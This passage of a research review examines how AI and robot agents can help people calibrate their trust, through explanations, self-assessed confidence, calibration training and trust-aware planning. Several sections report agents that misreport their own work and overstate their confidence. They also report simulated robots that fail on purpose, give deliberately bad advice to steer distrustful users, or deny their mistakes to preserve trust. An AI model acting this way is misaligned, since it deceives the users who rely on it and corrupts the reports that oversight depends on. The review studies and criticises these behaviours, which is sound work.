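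All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt. One group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action. If the image showed a stove where the snapshot showed empty floor, the missing stove was a likely cause of the failure. Participants with these images identified the cause 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for those without. The group with the images took no longer and reported less mental effort.

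These are large benefits, but the researchers had made the agent's failure easier to find. They deliberately trained the agent to be brittle, and one of the four snapshots always showed the moment it went wrong. In ordinary use, someone would first have to find that moment among thousands of others.

Explanations can also reveal faults that don't yet show in an agent's behaviour. In the strategy game studied by Anderson and colleagues, the agent's reward bars showed heavy predicted penalties for hurting friendly units, even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its Q-values still included the risk of such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed that the predicted penalties were too large, and all of them had seen the reward bars. They made up only about one in eight of those who saw the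 bars, but none of these people had any training in AI.

People with AI training may benefit more from saliency maps. In the study by Huber and colleagues, participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent in 2.5 of 3 comparisons on average when they saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps, but in only 1.6 when they saw the clips alone. This is weak evidence, because these groups had only four or five people each.

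Engineers can also test an explanation before relying on it. Huber and colleagues describe earlier work on a Space Invaders agent that could not see the player's laser cannon. Counterfactual images for this agent changed many objects but not the cannon, which helped people identify the faulty agent. An engineer who noticed this could move only the cannon, run the agent again from that state, and see whether it acted differently.

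## Can an agent tell users how competent it is?

Users cannot learn from an explanation of one decision how often the agent succeeds. The agent could instead estimate its chance of success and report it, either before it starts or while it works. If a robot reports a 60 per cent chance of moving a wine glass safely and the task requires more than 75 per cent, the user can move the glass themselves. The report helps only if it is accurate, and most agents tested so far have overestimated their chances.

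### From simulated runs to a statement

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues describe a way to produce such reports, which they call machine self-confidence. Their example is a delivery truck that must cross a road network before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. The truck isn't a reinforcement learning agent, because its software plans the route from a model that engineers wrote. But the method needs only a policy and a way to simulate its outcomes, and the paper cites work that applied a version of the method to deep reinforcement learning agents.

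The agent assesses itself in four steps:

1. It simulates the task many times, following its policy from the current situation, and records the total reward of each run.
2. It compares each total with the user's standard, which is the lowest total the user would accept.
3. It calculates two averages over all the runs. G is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, with runs that miss it counting as 0. L is the average amount by which runs fall short, with runs that meet it counting as 0.
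4. It combines the two averages into a score and turns the score into words.

score = (G − L) / (G + L)

The score is −1 if every run falls short of the user's standard and 1 if every run exceeds it. With the wine glass, a robot gains 3 points if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails. If its chance of success is 0.9 and the user's standard is 0, G is 2.7, L is 0.9 and the score is 0.5. At a 0.75 chance of success, G and L are equal and the score is 0. Below that, letting the robot act loses points on average, and at 0.6 the score is −0.33.

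This score reflects how far outcomes fall on either side of the user's standard, whereas a Q-value is only an average. But the score can still hide rare disasters. An even chance of gaining 25 or losing 5 scores 0.67, the same as a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 with a 1 per cent chance of losing 19.8. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A user who can't tolerate a large loss also needs to see the worst outcomes.

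A good policy can get a low score if the task is hard. In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the truck followed the best possible policy but its score was negative, because the gang caught it slightly more often than it got through.

### Whether such reports help people

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested these reports with 155 people online. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could drive it by hand or let it drive itself. A planning algorithm, not reinforcement learning, chose the robot's route. The robot ran 100 simulations of each task and reported "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good" confidence, with boundaries at scores of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. On this scale, the wine-glass robot would report "good" confidence at a 0.9 chance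 of success and "bad" at 0.6.

Teams failed significantly less often when the robot gave these reports than when it gave none, but they also abandoned more tasks. They lost 3 of the 5 available points for abandoning a task and all 5 for failing, so abandoning was probably sensible in some cases. People did more of the driving themselves after a poor report and less after a good one. Their ratings of their trust in the robot barely changed, which again suggests that ratings don't always reflect changes in reliance.

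Some participants had a robot that picked its self-assessments at random, and people tended to follow them whether or not they were accurate. A bad self-assessment can therefore do more harm than none. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a self-assessment made before a long task can quickly go out of date.

### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent can be uncertain about an outcome because the world is partly random. The truck may have a perfect model of the gang's habits and still be unable to predict which way the gang will turn at the next junction. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of this uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

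An agent can also be uncertain because it has little experience of a situation, and more experience reduces this kind of uncertainty. One common way to estimate it is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where the models had little data.

Both estimates can fail in new conditions. Suppose the robot practised only with dry glasses, has no sensor for water, and now faces a wet glass. Its real chance of success is 0.6, but its simulations still model the glass as dry and give 0.9, so it reports "good" confidence when it should report "bad". A million more simulations would give the same result. Several models trained on the same dry glasses would probably also give 0.9, because none has information that distinguishes the wet glass from a dry one.

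Israelsen and colleagues trace such failures to designers' assumptions. The truck's designers may have allowed for the gang's usual movements but not for weather that upsets the roadside sensors. In their framework, the agent should therefore assess five things: the likely outcomes, how well it has solved the planning problem, how well its model fits the world, whether it has understood what the user wants, and how past attempts at similar tasks went. They provide worked-out calculations only for the first two. They discuss the fit between model and world, which matters most for the wet glass, as an open problem.

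### Calibration and scoring rules

Language-model agents can state their confidence as a number without running simulations. These statements are calibrated if the agent succeeds in 80 per cent of the tasks where it states 80 per cent, and likewise for every other figure. Here is an invented record of 100 tasks:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate | Gap in percentage points |
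|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is 13 points, which researchers call an expected calibration error of 0.13. A user who needs a 75 per cent chance of success would give the agent the tasks in the top row, but the agent succeeds at only 70 per cent of them.

An agent that states its average success rate every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, using AUROC, the probability that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

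A scoring rule gives each statement a penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score:

penalty = (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent's true chance of success is 0.7 and it states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 0.9, the average penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Stating 0.5 also gives 0.25, so overstating and understating the chance of success by 0.2 raise the penalty equally.

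Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. One makes the penalty the distance between c and y. The task of estimating defendants' risk used this rule, and extreme answers could lose fewer points than honest ones. An agent trained on it would learn to claim certainty.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train language models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

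reward = y − (c − y)²

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 now earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 earns −0.04.

Under this reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, but it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which increases with p. Some other proper rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. With the logarithmic rule, an honest answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

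Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions whose supporting passages were sometimes missing. With the new reward, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1 per cent compared with 63.0). On six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore made the model's confidence less trustworthy on unfamiliar questions. The new reward made it much more trustworthy, but a model whose confidence is off by about 21 percentage points still can't safely decide which tasks to hand to a person.

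These were single answers, but an agent working through a long task can take a sensible step and still fail in the end. Hathidara (2026) therefore used a training method that scores the confidence an agent states at each step against the outcome of the whole attempt (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*). In a text game, this training cut a seven-billion-parameter agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

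Hathidara also checked what the agent had learned, since confidence can seem to predict success merely because some tasks are easy or an attempt is at a particular stage. In recorded attempts, a formula using only the step number and output length did about as well as the trained confidence, or better, in two of three environments. From the first step of live play onwards, the agent's confidence distinguished tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This is enough if an agent always fails the same tasks, but it helps little if the agent fails at random.

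### Agents' predictions on long tasks

Without such training, language-model agents have mostly been too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks, then had a fresh copy of the same model inspect each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three other models to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Developers usually train such models partly by reinforcement learning.

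| Model | When it gave its estimate | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | After the work | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Before the work | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B (small) | Before the work | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | Before the work | about 80% | 42% |

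The predictions vary far less than the success rates, so users can't compare models by asking them how well they will do. For one task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent judges its chances better once it has seen its own work. In the coding study, estimates before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence. Estimates partway through fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount for successes and failures. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 to 17 per cent between the first quarter and the third.

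An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found the opposite trend for Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they progressed through coding tasks. Only four of the ten models tested became significantly better at telling successes from failures between the start and end of the tasks.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that a model could complete about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices made sense given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After seeing some of their failures, the Claude Sonnet models and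 GPT-4.5 declined more contracts and earned more, while other models hardly changed.

The best results for untrained confidence come from research tasks, where an agent searches the web for an answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in *Last Step Matters*. Confidence stated at the end of the task separated correct answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, none of the measures they tried had an AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 when the task was 90 per cent complete.

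Li and colleagues found that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence may apply to a plan they later drop. In one successful search, an agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four steps, then rose to 85 per cent when it found the right person's page. A user who stopped it at step four would have ended a search that was going to succeed. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and using its final confidence to decide whether to run the task again. This is reasonable for web searches, where a failed attempt mostly wastes time and money, but it doesn't protect users when an agent can do damage before it finishes, such as deleting a database.

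Final confidence probably works better for searches than for code because a search can turn up a page that confirms the answer, while code may look right and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen. In the coding study, asking the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, it lowered estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, which made the average estimate more accurate but didn't help users find the failures.

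Agents also make unfounded claims about their work without being asked for a number. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research projects, quotes one agent as writing that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 per cent of the cases of misaligned behaviour.

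Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks. Newer models may therefore be right about how often they fail without being much better at identifying which tasks they failed.

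### What users do with stated confidence

Users rarely notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. The study concerned AI advice in general, not reinforcement learning agents.

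Only 26 per cent of the group with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. That group's rate of misuse, meaning adoption of the AI's wrong suggestions, was 41 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for people with the calibrated AI. The underconfident AI led people to reject more of its correct suggestions. Advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. An error of ten points in stated confidence therefore removed around two fifths of the benefit, and the agents in the table above were off by 13 to 55 points.

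In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and showed them during practice whether each answer was right. About 74 per cent of those with the overconfident AI now recognised that it was overconfident, and misuse fell. But they also came to distrust the AI's suggestions and rejected more of the correct ones, so their overall results did not significantly improve.

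People can learn to correct for bad confidence figures under easier conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. They improved steadily even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they could practise many times and didn't have to weigh the AI's answer against their own. Someone who delegates one long task a day and finds out a week later whether it went well has far less feedback to learn from.

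The agent's incentives can make this harder still. An agent trained on human approval may learn to sound certain because people like certainty. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analysed a two-round game in which an agent that gains from being used reports its confidence and a user decides whether to delegate. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because the agent can do better by misreporting. If it cares little enough about the future, its best choice is to exaggerate. For a reporting pattern that they measured, misreporting destroyed 68 per cent of the benefit of delegation. A user who understood the pattern could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest. If an agent states 90 per cent for easy and hard tasks alike, even a user who knows it exaggerates can't tell which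 tasks are hard.

### The agent's word or its record

Rabanser and colleagues ask, as a question for research, whether users could be shown reliability measured from past runs instead of the agent's own statements. They have not tested this on users, but existing results allow a rough comparison of the two.

If GLM-5.2 had stated its average success rate, 73 per cent, for every command-line task, its Brier score would have been at most 0.20, slightly better than the 0.21 it got by judging each task separately. The two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 with their own predictions and would have scored about 0.25 or better by stating their averages. This comparison slightly favours the averages because they come from the same tasks, but a past average that was wrong by ten points would add only 0.01 to the score. For these models, the average success rate from past runs would have been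 about as accurate as the agent's own judgement or much more accurate.

The result changes when developers train a model to state its confidence accurately. The model that Damani and colleagues trained this way had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) on the kind of question it had practised, compared with 0.24 if it had always stated its average accuracy. Its stated confidence therefore gave useful information about individual questions that the average did not.

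An agent's measured record is the better guide when many past runs resemble the current task and the agent's confidence does a poor job of separating its successes from its failures. The record also helps users choose between agents, since all of them can be given the same tests. The agent's own statement is better when it draws on something specific to the current case, such as a page that confirms an answer, and tests have shown that its confidence does separate successes from failures on similar tasks. Users can't rely on either when conditions differ from those of past runs, such as when the agent must handle a wet glass and every past run used a dry one.

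Users could also see the agent's stated confidence alongside its actual success rate, for example as "when this agent states 90 per cent, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time". Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction of this kind cut GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction can't help the model distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail, so most of the corrected figures would be close to its average success rate of 35 per cent. They would still be much more accurate than the 73 per cent a user had been seeing. The correction needs updating whenever the developer changes the agent, because the new version may be more or less overconfident.

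For simple facts about progress, such as whether the agent has run the tests, software logs are safer to rely on than the agent's own reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that these reports are useful for diagnosing problems but unsafe as the only authority when trusted records can show the same thing. Success rates based on past runs call for the same caution. If the developer counts every task the agent reported as finished, the success rate will be as inflated as the agent's claims.

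## Should an agent track and influence its user's trust?

An agent that reports its chance of success leaves the user to decide how to use that information. Some researchers have gone further and designed agents that estimate how much the user trusts them and choose actions partly to change that trust. This can help when the agent uses its estimate to decide when to give true, relevant information. But an agent free to influence trust in any way may get more reward by misleading the user, and some agents do in simulations.

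Almost all the agents in this section follow plans calculated from a model of the user, not policies trained with reinforcement learning. The danger applies to both, because a trained agent rewarded for the same results would have the same incentive.

### How a robot can plan around trust

Chen and colleagues call their design for the table-clearing robot a trust-POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's trust, represented as a whole number from 1 to 7. The robot gives each of the seven values a probability and revises these probabilities as it sees what happens, without asking the user about trust.

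One equation describes how trust changes after each attempt:

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑ θₜ + βₑ, σₑ²)

Here θₜ is trust before the attempt, N is a bell-shaped distribution, and e is the event, such as the robot succeeding with a bottle or the user stepping in at the glass. For each event, α and β set the average trust afterwards, and σ sets how much people vary around it. In the data, trust rose after a success, fell after a failure, and stayed the same or fell slightly after the user stepped in.

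Two more equations connect trust to behaviour:

b = S(mθ + n)

P = S(b r₁ + (1 − b) r₂)

The user assigns probability b to the robot succeeding with this object, and lets it act with probability P. The payoffs for success and failure are r₁ and r₂, and m and n are fitted separately for each object. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose m is 0.5 and n is −1.2 for the wine glass. A user with a trust of 4 believes the robot has a 69 per cent chance of success and lets it take the glass 33 per cent of the time. A user with a trust of 6 believes the chance is 86 per cent and lets it proceed 79 per cent of the time. If the robot initially considers these two levels equally likely, its estimate of the probability that the user has the higher level rises from 50 to 71 per cent when the user lets it take the glass, and falls to 24 per cent when the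 user steps in.

The robot then plans its actions across all five objects. It weighs the points each action could earn against what the action would reveal about the user's trust and how it would change that trust.

### Bottles first, glass last

In a sample run, the robot moved the three bottles, then the can, and attempted the glass only after its estimate of the user's trust had risen. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass, because it was worth the most points, and the user intervened.

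Chen and colleagues compared the two robots with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. When the robot took trust into account, people online stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. With the real arm, the reductions were 100 per cent for the can and 71 per cent for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

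Trust scores rose by similar amounts with both robots. The trust-aware robot did better because it attempted the glass after trust had risen instead of before.

The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake and any rise in trust was justified. The experiments are good evidence that the method can reduce the effects of undertrust, but they don't show that it can correct overtrust. They also don't show that the robot needed to track trust, because the comparison robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, which is the worst order for a cautious user. A robot that always began with the bottles might have done as well as the trust-aware one.

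### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass. If the robot can't fail on purpose, its best plan is to start with the glass, because new users are the most likely to step in.

They then let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now starts with the can to find out how much the user trusts it. If the user steps in, trust is already low and the robot can move on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the user lets it take the can, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that the user will step in at the glass.

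This plan makes sense because failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, while an attempt at the glass loses 7.8 points on average. The deliberate failures are therefore worthwhile if they make the user about 12 percentage points more likely to step in. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people. In 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that could fail deliberately averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for a robot that maximised trust. The difference is small, and the comparison didn't include a robot that warned the user about the glass instead.

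Their robot arm couldn't speak, and they reasonably argue that a warning might not work anyway. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may ignore this after thousands of miles without trouble. However, deliberate failure also falsely teaches the user that the robot is bad at moving bottles, a side effect that the model's single trust score can't represent.

### Warnings when users rely too much

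A gentler approach is to warn users when their behaviour suggests overtrust. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, people either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined a picture of the road themselves. The drone's accuracy was 90 per cent in good weather but only 50 per cent in a storm, when people's accuracy was about 86 per cent.

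The system assumes that anyone who chooses automatic inspection believes the drone is better at the task than they are. If someone chooses it when the drone is worse, and also did so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints, the system shows a warning.

The analysis covered 116 people, all of whom could see the drone's current reliability on the screen. This display alone barely affected them. Without warnings, people inspected the road themselves 15 per cent of the time in good weather and 22 per cent in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. With a written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", they inspected it 63 per cent of the time in the storm. A red warning sign, a falling tone and a picture of a drone with cartoon eyes had smaller effects.

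Accuracy in the storm was 72 per cent with the written warning and 60 per cent without warnings. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is close to what the change in behaviour should produce. Moving 41 per cent of inspections from a drone that is right half the time to people who are right 86 per cent of the time should add about 15 percentage points.

The system has to detect when the drone performs worse than its user, which was easy here because the researchers controlled the drone's reliability. Some people may have obeyed the warning without changing their opinion of the drone. The experiment tested only overtrust, so it doesn't show whether a similar message would help people who rely on the drone too little.

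Showing information only when it is needed also saves users effort, since constantly monitoring it can increase their workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. The paper describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how likely the user is to rely on the AI with and without seeing its confidence, then uses those predictions to decide when to show it.

### Asking for help with hard tasks

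A robot can also avoid interruptions by asking for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. The human-robot team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, gained 1 if it asked for help, and got 0 if the supervisor interrupted.

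The robot succeeded with 75 per cent of hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 3 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 1.25 points. It should therefore try a hard object only if the supervisor has at least an 80 per cent chance of letting it continue. Using data from 33 people, the researchers estimated this chance at 94 per cent when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. By these estimates, the robot should try if the probability of high trust is above about 73 per cent, and the researchers' planning program produced the same threshold. The robot therefore asks for help mainly because it expects an interruption, and the prospect of building trust for later hardly affects the rule.

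In a test with 18 people, this robot achieved a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. But the researchers estimated that never asking for help with hard objects was only slightly better than always asking, at 1.02 points per object compared with 1. A robot that always asked should have scored about 76, so a rule that ignored trust might have achieved nearly half of the improvement.

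People reported more trust after working with the robot that asked for help. The model's estimate of the chance that a request would turn low trust into high trust was 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so requests may have no such effect.

This design works around undertrust without necessarily correcting it. The robot has a 75 per cent chance of success with a hard object whoever is supervising, but it asks a doubtful supervisor for help and attempts the object alone for a trusting one. Its requests therefore depend partly on its estimate of the supervisor's trust. If it instead asked whenever its chance of success was low, supervisors could learn from its requests which objects it handles badly.

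### Disclaimers that depend on the user

In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023) used messages to adjust how readily people accept advice. In their task, people look for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays and receive recommendations from an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time. The AI can add a disclaimer, ask the user for more information, or add nothing. In an earlier experiment, 118 participants changed their answers 26 per cent of the time with no added message, 23 per cent with the disclaimer and 22 per cent with the request.

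The adaptive system estimates the user's trust from how readily they accept recommendations. It then learns which message improves that user's accuracy, partly through a rule adapted from reinforcement learning. Simulated users based on the 118 people were right 63 per cent of the time with this system and 58 per cent of the time with no messages. With messages chosen at random, they did worse than with none, at 55 per cent.

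The gain is modest, since a user who always accepted the AI's advice would be right 60 per cent of the time. The system also needed one practice image with a known answer for every real case, which few workplaces could provide. No real person used the adaptive version in this research.

The messages also weren't honest. The disclaimer said that the image had qualities that might affect the AI's decision, but it appeared with every image. The AI also said it needed more information, but the user's reply had no effect on its recommendation. An honest version would show the disclaimer only for images the AI tends to get wrong, which would also tell users when to be careful.

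### When misleading the user pays

The main objection to these designs is that optimising over trust gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the user. If a false belief makes the user act in a way that earns more reward, the agent benefits from creating that belief.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear at each. If the robot assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it advises, its best plan is to give them deliberately bad advice. To get such a person to wear the gear, the robot recommends leaving it off. The bad advice also keeps trust low, so the person remains easy to steer.

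The robot may even push an undecided user towards distrust, because in this model a failure lowers trust twice as much as a success raises it. If the robot instead assumes that distrustful people ignore it and use their own judgement, it gains nothing by misleading them, so it gives honest advice.

The table shows results for an accurate robot whose user starts with low trust (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1). Scores closer to zero are better. In some runs, the robot also earned a bonus for correct recommendations.

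| What the robot assumes distrustful people do | What they really do | Bonus | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | The opposite | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |
| The opposite | Ignore the robot | No | −809 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | Ignore the robot | Yes | −763 | 0.35 |
| Ignore the robot | Ignore the robot | No | −711 | 0.48 |

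Manipulation therefore improves the score if the robot is right about its users. If the robot is wrong, the team does worse than with an honest robot, and the user ends up distrusting a robot that could have helped. The study involved no people, so it shows that an incentive to manipulate can arise, but not how often real users would behave in a way that creates it.

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied robots whose goals differ from the user's. In their example, a robot and a person set a table, and each wants the other to carry the plates. The robot could easily bring two plates at a time but brings only one, so the person infers that carrying is hard for it and fetches the rest. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls from 4 to 2.

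They also had ten volunteers balance a pole on a moving cart with a robot's help. The robot's goals were to keep the pole upright and to get the person to do more of the work. One version always helped, while the other deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start. People worked significantly more with the second version, but the pole stayed up for less time.

People misunderstood what the second robot was trying to do. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that it wanted to keep the pole upright averaged 3.45, compared with 5.60 for the helpful version. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well. The researchers wrote the misleading behaviour by hand, so the experiment shows that people can be misled this way, but not that a planning program would produce such behaviour.

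Losey and Sadigh see a benefit for robots used in rehabilitation, where too much help can stop patients from doing their own exercises. A patient might well agree to such a robot if someone explained beforehand what it would do, but the volunteers' answers suggest they didn't realise what the robot was doing.

### The denial that preserved trust

After a failure, an agent can also protect its user's trust by blaming something else. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people choose between sending simulated robots to deliver medicine and steering them by hand. The robots succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message, and the researchers estimated the messages' effects from the choices of 16 people.

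| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of any mistake | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

With so few people, the exact order is uncertain. But a robot that used these estimates to keep its user's trust high would deny its mistakes.

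Keeping that trust would also have lowered users' scores. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. Sending the robot alone therefore earned 50 × 0.75 − 100 × 0.25 = 12.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than steering it. People with high trust nearly always sent it alone, so they would have scored more if they had trusted it less. The message that best preserved trust therefore also did the most to keep users making this mistake. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot really is at fault, but designers would have to build that rule into a planning program.

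### Rewarding trust, requiring truth and telling the user

One reply to the objection is to reward the agent for gaining trust. The bonus Guo and colleagues used for this in their simulation stopped most of the manipulation, but the robot received it for correct recommendations, so it rewarded accuracy. A bonus for trust itself would favour messages like the denials.

The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last, where the robot still gives bad advice to users it predicts will do the opposite. The bonus barely lowers the mission score when users start with high trust, but it can lower the score more when they start with low trust, as the table shows.

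Another reply is to allow only truthful signals, which would rule out deliberate failures, false denials and requests for information that the agent won't use. But *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can change people's decisions by choosing which facts to disclose, even if every fact is true. Suppose a robot always succeeds with bottles but breaks nine glasses in ten, and its maker earns money whenever users let it act. It could move three bottles before reaching for the glass, and these real successes would mislead the user about the glass. Signals therefore also have to be relevant to the user's next decision, as the robot's record with glasses would be here.

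Designers could also tell users that the agent tries to influence their trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) tested a similar warning about the displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. People who were told that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did. A general warning can make people doubt honest messages too, without helping them identify the false ones.

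Knowing about possible manipulation doesn't always protect users either. Losey and Sadigh calculated what would happen in the plate example if the person knew that the robot might be misleading them. If the person was fairly sure that carrying plates took the robot little effort, the trick failed and the robot carried all the plates. But if the person had almost no idea how much effort it took, the robot still brought one plate and the person still ended up with 2 points instead of 4. Telling users about possible manipulation may therefore help new users least.

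Deception can also make an agent seem less honest but more skilful. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people rated a robot that playfully deceived them during handovers as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent than one that handed things over directly. They also rated it as slightly more competent and more enjoyable. An agent that tracks only its user's belief in its competence would miss most of this loss of trust.

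Users may find it harder to notice such influence as agents get better at estimating trust without asking. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a model that predicts people's trust preferences from their behaviour and the robot's movements during a shared chemistry task. The plan is for the robot to adjust its speed and distance based on people's body language and check whether each change increases their trust. But people may prefer a slow, distant robot even if it spills just as often. To calibrate trust, the robot would also need its measured success rate, and its designers would have to count a rise in trust above that rate as an error.

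## What can the organisation deploying the agent do?

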